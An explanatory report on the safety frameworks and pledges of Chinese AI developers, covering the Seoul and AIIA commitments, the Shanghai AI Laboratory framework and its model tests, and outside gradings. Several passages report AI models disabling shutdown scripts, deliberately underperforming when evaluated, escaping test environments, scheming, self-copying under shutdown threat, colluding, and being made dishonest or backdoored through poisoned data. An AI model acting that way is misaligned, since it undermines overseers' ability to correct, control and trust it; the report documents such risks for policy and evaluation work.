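# Frontier safety frameworks published by Chinese AI developers

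## What a safety framework is and what Chinese companies promised

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for in its strongest models, what results would stop a release, and who decides. Two Chinese developers have published something of this kind. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released a framework in July 2025, and the company DeepSeek released a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. Most other large Chinese developers have done no more than sign general safety commitments.

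"Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frameworks address severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's summary covers four risks and gives an internal ethics committee a say over the release of the company's stronger models.

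### The parts of a framework

An invented example shows how the parts of a framework fit together. A company fears that its next model could help criminals break into hospital networks, so its framework lists cyberattacks among the risks it covers. Before release, the company's engineers test the model on fifty practice networks. The framework sets a threshold, which is a level of ability or risk that requires a stated response once reached. In this case, if the model breaks into more than ten networks without help, the company will not release it as it stands. The model breaks into fourteen, so the engineers add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a check on who holds an account, and run the tests again. The danger that remains is the residual risk. A safety committee named in the framework weighs this risk and decides whether to release the model, offer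 it to a few trusted customers or keep it back.

The threshold is the most important part of a safety framework because it defines which test results would count against releasing a model. A company without one can run extensive tests and still release a model whatever the results. Some developers call a threshold a red line when it marks risk they regard as unacceptable.

The example also assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Many Chinese developers instead release open weights, meaning they publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the parameters after that. The filter and the account check are not part of the download, so the test that matters for an open-weight release is the one run without them.

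Twelve companies had a framework at the last full count. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, listed them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. None of them is Chinese. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the number at "at least 12", more than double the number a year earlier. The next *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, again counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. DeepSeek would be the thirteenth company if a summary counts as a framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory is not on METR's list because it is a research institute rather than a company.

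Most Chinese companies are outside this group, but membership is a modest standard and does not prove much about a company's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve documents against common criteria, and the median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every peer would reach only 54%. The commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Companies also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of large AI developers by outside experts, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if they neared a red line.

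### Pledges and government guidance

Voluntary pledges and government guidance are easy to mistake for frameworks. A voluntary pledge is a short text that many companies sign together. It may include a promise to write a framework, but it doesn't contain any company's own tests or thresholds. Government guidance sets out what officials expect of a whole industry.

The Chinese guidance could be mistaken for a company's safety framework because of its name. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. It drew up the document with research institutes and companies under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society,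 including the possibility that AI escapes human control. It proposes technical and administrative measures against each and adds guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems.

The guidance overlaps with company frameworks on several points. One of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms from an open model and that no developer can then repair every copy. It also grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and matches the response to the grade.

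But the guidance is addressed to everyone, so a developer could follow all of it without publishing which test result would make it hold back one of its own models.

### The Seoul commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, each company pledged to publish its own safety framework focused on severe risks. The UK government announced the commitments with South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul, with sixteen companies as the first signatories. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

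The signatories also agreed on what the framework should contain. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. The thresholds may depend on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk or the setting in which people use the model, but it has to be possible to check whether a model has crossed one. A company may keep developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

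Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home government. They may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly. Neither exception releases them from their promise to publish the framework itself.

Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models that now goes by the name Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer cautions against reading their absence as lack of interest. MiniMax, which makes multimodal models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, an open-source developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu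 Lee, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the frameworks were due.

None of the three Chinese signatories kept the promise in 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary written after that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that none had fulfilled the commitments and called compliance elsewhere patchy. METR's list supports this and allows a rough comparison. All twelve companies it lists with frameworks are among the twenty signatories it accounts for, so twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China have a framework, while none of the three Chinese signatories does. The twelve include Nvidia and Magic, which signed on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI.

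Three companies are too few to conclude much about China. Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published a framework either. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a user's own device.

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu AI has published a framework. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed Zhipu among the companies that had not published one, and the institute's July 2026 edition lists the framework as "not published" and recommends that the company publish one. The later entry is more credible because it agrees with METR and corrects the institute's earlier finding. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists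 broadly agree that it can be done safely. This position is more drastic than anything in the Seoul text, but it doesn't commit the company to any tests or thresholds.

Law probably explains part of the difference between Chinese and Western signatories. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The institute found no public position from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But law cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral, a French company that signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, still had no framework in the July 2026 index.

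### The AIIA commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including all three that had signed in Seoul, endorsed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, which works closely with the ministry's own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek among the signatories, and AI Frontiers adds Tencent. The signatories therefore included most of the country's leading developers.

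The signatories agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout the development of a model. In Concordia AI's summary, they promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, including by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- strengthen the security of their data;
- do the same for the software and hardware that AI runs on;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
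- advance research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and for AI in robots and other machines.

Much of this resembles the Seoul text, in places word for word, and Singer sees this as good reason to think that Seoul directly inspired it. The Chinese text has fuller requirements on the security of data and critical infrastructure. It also adds a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects, a field in which Chinese companies are especially strong.

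The AIIA commitments mainly lack Seoul's emphasis on thresholds. The Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company will do on reaching one, while the AIIA commitments call for tests but put less emphasis on what should follow a bad result. Neither Singer's comparison nor Concordia AI's summary mentions a duty to publish a framework or a date for doing so. A company could therefore honour the AIIA commitments in full without producing the document that Seoul required. Singer suggests an economic explanation: red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on technology companies that had lasting effects. This is conjecture, but it fits the priority Chinese policy gives to growth.

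The AIIA commitments have no binding means of enforcement, but CAICT did follow up on them. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation, so that it could compile best practices for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred them to the best-known safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Concordia AI reads this follow-up as a sign of serious intent.

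The ministry's involvement may matter more in the long run than the wording of the 2024 commitments. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge, work that Singer describes as a foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the pattern holds, the 2024 commitments could be an early draft of regulation. As of September 2026, the closest thing to a national text on frontier risk was still the guidance from a different body, TC260.

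### The second round in July 2025

The companies' promises came up again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association launched in February, alongside the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

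*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and does not seem set up to test models itself, although several of its members do. It also found the association's claim to government support credible, but the exact relationship unclear. The association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is closer to the wording of the Seoul commitments than to that of the AIIA commitments. AI Frontiers reported that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, so it is in no position to hold companies to such thresholds.

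The revision was small, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers. AI Frontiers also reported that some important companies were missing from the second round, "notably including DeepSeek", but it named no others and gave no reason. DeepSeek's endorsement of the first round is well attested, and its absence from the second does not mean that it withdrew.

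Signing safety commitments has been a poor predictor of which companies would publish. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and was missing in July 2025, yet it issued a policy summary seventeen months later. Zhipu AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the first AIIA round but still had no published framework in the July 2026 index.

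## The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

China's first detailed frontier safety framework came from a research institute rather than from the companies that had promised to write one. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, announced it at the World AI Conference in July 2025 as part of a set of safety projects called SafeWork. The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI, whose technical staff also contributed to a long accompanying report of test results.

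The two organisations offer the framework as an example for other developers to follow. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, quotes the laboratory as saying that the framework "serves as a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers". Because a guideline is not binding, the laboratory could release a model that fails the framework's tests without breaking a promise.

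The state-backed laboratory has close ties to officials. It organised one of the conference's main sessions with a Shanghai district government, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, praised Zhou's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. The law holds that safety should improve in proportion to ability, so that a chart of one against the other would show a 45-degree line. Zhou had proposed it a year earlier, along with the idea of yellow and red lines, and the framework turns it into a procedure.

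### From identifying risks to governance

The procedure has six stages, which version 2.0 of July 2026 keeps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion text for open-weight models, goes through them in order:

1. Identification: the developer lists the severe harms that its model could cause or help people to cause.
2. Thresholds: it sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning signs.
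3. Analysis: it studies the risks before building the model, tests the model before release, and keeps watching for problems afterwards.
4. Evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone according to the risk.
5. Mitigation: it adds safeguards and evaluates the model again until the risk is acceptable.
6. Governance: risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company oversee the other stages.

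For the identification stage, the laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four groups by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human oversight. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, for example in a power grid. Systemic risks arise when many people use AI and existing laws and institutions cannot cope with the effects. The source of a risk affects which safeguards could work. For example, an identity check may stop a criminal from using a model, but it does nothing about a model that resists its operators.

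### How the E-T-C analysis works

The framework considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C) together, because a model's abilities alone do not determine how dangerous it is. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the tools and oversight around it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

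In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the technical report that accompanied the framework, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed cyber offence in terms of environments, threat sources and capabilities. The environments ranged from rented servers that hide a criminal's identity to a secret state facility with its own stock of undisclosed software flaws. The threat sources ranged from attackers who want to automate cheap attacks to state-sponsored groups that strike many strategic targets at once. The capabilities included specialist security knowledge and general skill in reasoning, writing code and using tools.

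For one experiment based on this analysis, Chen and colleagues chose a moderately knowledgeable attacker who uses an AI agent to exploit known weaknesses more quickly. They gave the agent a computer with standard hacking tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install more software. The agent had to break into a target system inside a sealed test environment and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a "flag", as in the capture-the-flag puzzles that security professionals use for practice.

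### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to the outcome behind a red line. In the previous section's invented hospital example, the red line might be a model that can disable hospitals across a country, and the yellow line a model that helps a moderately skilled criminal break into one hospital. Adding a yellow line gives a developer time to act, which a red line alone does not.

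The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model as usual but must keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards, controlled deployment and, according to Tse and colleagues, specific authorisation. For a red-zone model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

Version 2.0 sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its safeguards for the yellow zone include identity checks on users, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy it. All of these require the developer to keep the model on its own servers.

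### The tests of July 2025

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from seven developers in seven risk areas. Eight of the models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line, but many were in the yellow zone for at least one risk. The table lists the results by area and the changes the laboratory made in its February 2026 update to the report.

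| Risk area | Behaviour tested | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack without human help | All models green | 17 complex attack scenarios added |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; answering or refusing hazardous questions | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No new tests |
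| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow | Newer models tested |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of bad training data added |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's aims while pursuing others | All models green | Agents that change their own memory and tools added |
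| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of shutdown added |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone given | No new tests |

The capture-the-flag results show what a green rating meant. Each agent had one run at each of forty professional-level puzzles, with up to three answers and thirty messages per run. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did best, solving ten puzzles (25%). OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models each solved nine (22.5%), while some of the smallest models solved none. The fastest human competitors had finished most of the solved puzzles in under eleven minutes, though models also solved two that had taken people 42 and 132 minutes.

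A model's knowledge of security was a poor guide to its ability to break into systems. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b answered 83% of the questions in one security quiz correctly but solved none of the puzzles. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers, made much more difference. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the puzzles with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on, although its quiz scores hardly changed.

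These success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could have achieved, because an attacker could run an agent many times and would not stop after thirty messages. Of the 90 successful solutions, 83 came with the model's first answer, and models rarely succeeded after a wrong first answer.

The biological and chemical result is the least certain. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they said any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment. Their tests measured whether a model knew hazardous facts, refused to share them and could spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure. A model might do well on these tests and still offer little help to someone who lacks materials, equipment or practical skill. The tests could also understate the risk, since a model might supply the one step that such a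 person was missing. A cautious developer would treat "not ruled out" as yellow, at least until it had done the deeper assessment.

Collusion received no zone because it depends on interactions between agents and cannot be judged from a single model's ability. However, Chen and colleagues reported that safety scores for collusion, cyber offence and persuasion had gradually declined in newer models.

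### Later tests and monitoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the technical report in February, under the same title. They tested 13 newer models, eight of them from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Tencent. They gave rapid progress as a reason for the update, citing METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability was doubling about every seven months.

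The clearest change was in persuasion, where the newer reasoning models were significantly more capable than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also tested a training method that makes models harder to persuade. It reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. The method is useful when one AI agent tries to manipulate another, but it does not protect a person talking to a persuasive model.

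The work on deception found that when 1–5% of the training data was contaminated, models became dishonest on subjects unrelated to the contaminated data. Cleaner data improved honesty only slightly.

For uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory studied agents that store memories and build their own tools, which can lead them to pick up unsafe habits as they work. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. In a study of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, taking part did not appear to make them less safe.

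In cyber offence, agents could still solve easier puzzles quickly but failed at those that required long planning. The laboratory also set AI attackers against AI defenders in repeated rounds, which helped the defenders repair more weaknesses.

It is hard to say whether the models had moved closer to a red line overall. The 2025 report's overview gave a zone for almost every test, but the overview in version 1.5 gives none. The two editions also used different models and partly different tests.

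Concordia AI follows the trend more regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. An early analysis, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index reached by any model rose within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risk. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the platform rather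 than to the models.

### Adapting the framework to open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) wrote the November 2026 companion text for developers that publish open weights, because these developers cannot rely on the yellow zone's main safeguards.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open model by the most dangerous version that someone else could make from it. Before release, the developer should try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful purposes, then measure what the altered version can do. Capabilities that would be tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

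A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk would stay acceptable even after malicious changes. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, limit access to vetted users or offer it through its own servers while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after its weights are public, the platforms and companies that host or use it are responsible for responding.

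Tse and colleagues regard removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Removing knowledge from a model after training is a much weaker defence. Researchers have defeated advanced methods for doing this by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

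The companion text also gives arguments for release. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, defenders can run it on their own systems, and poorer countries can adapt it to local needs. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how much risk a release adds beyond what is already available. A model more capable than the best closed ones would need the strictest tests, while one far behind them would need only light checks. Under this approach, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative effect.

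The framework's treatment of loss of control is more debatable. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI leave it out of the risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red line for loss of control still applies. But nobody can withdraw an open model that proves hard to control, which seems a good reason for caution even without such evidence.

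### Whether the lines can decide a release

The framework works better as a procedure than as a rule for deciding releases. Chen and colleagues reported every model's success rate on the hacking puzzles, but they did not set the rate at which a model would enter the yellow zone. A rate of 25% counted as green, but a reader cannot tell whether 40% would have. The test therefore lacks the checkable thresholds that the Seoul commitments require.

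The companion text leaves even more to judgement. Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor to the E-T-C analysis, societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together create more risk than society can absorb. They say developers should weigh all four factors "through a holistic judgment" rather than test each one separately. Two developers could therefore apply the method honestly and reach opposite decisions. The same model could also be acceptable in a resilient country and unacceptable in a less resilient one, although an open release would reach both.

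Chen and colleagues call their boundaries preliminary and say that the work reflects their current understanding. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody has yet set thresholds specific to open-weight models, and they invite others to improve on their text. This caution is fair in a first attempt, since a precise number with little evidence behind it could give false confidence, but a company that wants to make a binding commitment would still have to choose its own numbers.

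The laboratory tested models that were already available, so the published tests could not have determined whether those models were released. None of the 31 models in the two reports was its own, even though it presented a reasoning model, SafeWork-R1, at the same conference as the framework. Testing other developers' models is useful to the public, but it does not show what the laboratory would do if one of its own models reached a red line.

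Z.ai has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of the companion text's eight named contributors work at the company, which signed the Seoul commitments but had no published framework in July 2026. However, the text makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to follow them. It cites the company's GLM-5.3 model as an example of a staged release, in which vetted security partners had access first and the weights were released last. Z.ai announced that release in August, three months before the companion text appeared, and Tse and colleagues do not present it as a decision made under the framework.

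A Tsinghua University page describes the 2025 technical report by Chen and colleagues as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions". Such institutions could use the laboratory's tests even if no developer has agreed to stop a release because of the results.

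## What surveys found about company practice

Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown quickly since 2023, but most of it comes from universities. The companies that build the models have published much less about their own testing. When outside experts graded three of the largest companies in mid-2026, none had published a safety framework.

### Research and pledges since 2023

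Concordia AI publishes a recurring report on AI safety in China, with editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The first appeared shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit and named 13 research groups as important for safety. The second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), set a stricter standard and listed only the 11 groups with a senior researcher who had guided at least three papers on frontier safety. Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 such papers a month, up from about six a month in the preceding period.

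ByteDance's Responsible AI team was the only company team among the four newcomers to the list. It worked on watermarks for AI-written text and on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed one of the team's unlearning papers among the best safety papers of 2023. But researchers based in the United States had done this work, so it is weak evidence of how ByteDance tested its models in China.

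Other companies took part through joint papers and technical standards. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI and Peking University showed that an attacker could plant hidden triggers in AI agents that shop online or use other tools. Ant Group, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent helped write or review two international standards, published in April 2024, for testing AI applications and language models. Ant employees wrote most of the language model standard. The application standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", in which a system's freedom to act leads to unintended consequences.

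None of this amounts to testing a model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, before release. A company's researchers can publish good work on watermarks while its product teams release a model without such tests. *The State of AI Safety in China* also found that the industry associations working on safety were mainly concerned with content and data security.

The pledges became more ambitious after that. The AIIA commitments of December 2024 included a promise of rigorous testing. The alliance has since added commitments on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

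Research also grew. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted about 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the 2024 figure is an average and these are totals for single months, but the increase is large. Most of the research groups were still at universities.

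*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a policy proposal written after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, stated that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. It added that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before releasing the model's weights.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area. They used an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies against each other, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

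The table sets the three Chinese companies beside xAI and Mistral, which also received failing grades, and Anthropic, which came first.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
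| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. But it concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, because the three companies that failed are from the United States, China and Europe. Two of the three Chinese companies ranked above xAI and Mistral.

xAI's grades suggest that publishing a framework earns little credit on its own. The company had one, yet it scored only one step higher for safety frameworks than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. The reviewers found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

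A company without a framework can still score above an F in this area. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they work under. But DeepSeek works under the same rules and still failed, so the reviewers must have seen some difference between the companies. They credited Z.ai with useful systems for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models used inside the company. They noted that Alibaba Cloud has both its Qwen team and a separate security team working on safety. The summary of progress lists nothing for DeepSeek.

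The grades for risk assessment are better evidence of company practice, because they cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promises. These include tests for dangerous capabilities, trials that measure how much a model helps people to cause harm, and testing by outsiders before release. All three Chinese companies failed in this area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did much better on current harms, a category that includes privacy, watermarking and results on standard safety benchmarks. Each received a C-, compared with Meta's D-.

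Since the previous edition in December 2025, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F and Z.ai from a D to a D-, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. Two US companies, OpenAI and xAI, also received lower grades.

The grades are limited evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel with a different outlook might have graded every company more generously. Such a bias would not obviously disadvantage Chinese companies in particular, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also would not affect the factual finding about frameworks.

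Missing information is a bigger problem, because Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the survey. The reviewers could not have given DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud credit for any tests that the companies neither published nor described to the institute. The index also predates DeepSeek's policy summary by about five months, so its finding that DeepSeek had published nothing is out of date.

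### How many models came with test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, did a narrower survey, counting published test results model by model. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Nine models, or 1.1%, had such a result by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

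The timing of published results matters most for open-weight models, because a month after launch it is too late to stop people who have already downloaded the weights from using them.

The count cannot show how much testing took place, because companies may have tested models privately. It also treats every release alike, although many are minor. If a company published thorough test results for its main model and then released nineteen smaller or slightly altered versions without new results, only one release in twenty would count as having a published result, even though the company had tested the model that posed the greatest risk. The count also starts in 2021, so it includes years when hardly anyone tested for severe risks, which could hide a recent improvement.

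However, minor releases cannot explain the whole gap. If nine out of ten of the 857 models were minor, about 86 important ones would remain. Even if all 31 published results were for important models, nearly two-thirds of those models would have no result, and only about one in ten would have had a result by launch.

The count could also overstate testing for severe risks, because a published safety result might concern offensive language or political content rather than cyberattacks or loss of control. The reported figures cover only Chinese companies, so they do not show how far these companies lag behind American or European ones.

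### The dispute over relying on regulation

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do fairly well on everyday harms and badly on tests for severe risks, which fits the rules they have to follow. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories that treat safety as a compliance obligation and regulators who concentrate on content. Observers disagree about whether a company can reasonably leave severe risks to the government.

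Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety, and urged all three Chinese companies to do their own safety research. However, the December 2025 edition had found that Chinese rules give companies stronger baseline accountability than their Western competitors on some indicators.

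Incident reporting shows how both judgements can be right. An overview by the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes two sets of Chinese rules. Since August 2023, generative AI providers who detect illegal content or misuse have had to stop it promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Since January 2023, rules on deepfakes have required providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report the incident. Anthropic, by contrast, voluntarily promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic safety standard.

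The Chinese duties have the advantage of being law, so a company cannot drop them when a competitor pulls ahead, as several Western developers did with their pledges to pause. But they apply to content and misuse that a provider has already detected, while Anthropic's promise applies to what a model is able to do, possibly before anyone has misused it. This difference is decisive for severe risks, since a report filed after a successful biological attack would come too late.

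ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT invites companies to register for its safety evaluations, and notes that Chinese rules do not require regular red teaming. A company could therefore comply with the law and never find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon. If a company does no more than the law requires about severe risks, "complete passivity" is a fair criticism of its approach to them, but not of its handling of everyday harms.

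Regulation may come to cover more of these risks, but for now a company that waits for government instructions has no threshold for severe risks. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with vice-chairs from CAICT and several security bodies. At its first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year include agent safety and a system for grading the security of AI applications. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that the government already has the tools to make safety frameworks compulsory, and that doing so would serve its stated goals.

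Measures from April 2026 require companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. DeepSeek's policy gives such a committee a role in decisions about its riskier open-weight releases. It is unclear whether the measures prompted DeepSeek to write the policy, but the company went beyond them by publishing how the committee would be involved.

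### Ten developers compared

The table shows what is known about Shanghai AI Laboratory and the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count as of 5 December 2026. The evidence that Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework dates from the index's cut-off in June. The evidence for Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun is METR's list from late 2025, so any of these six could have published a framework since then.

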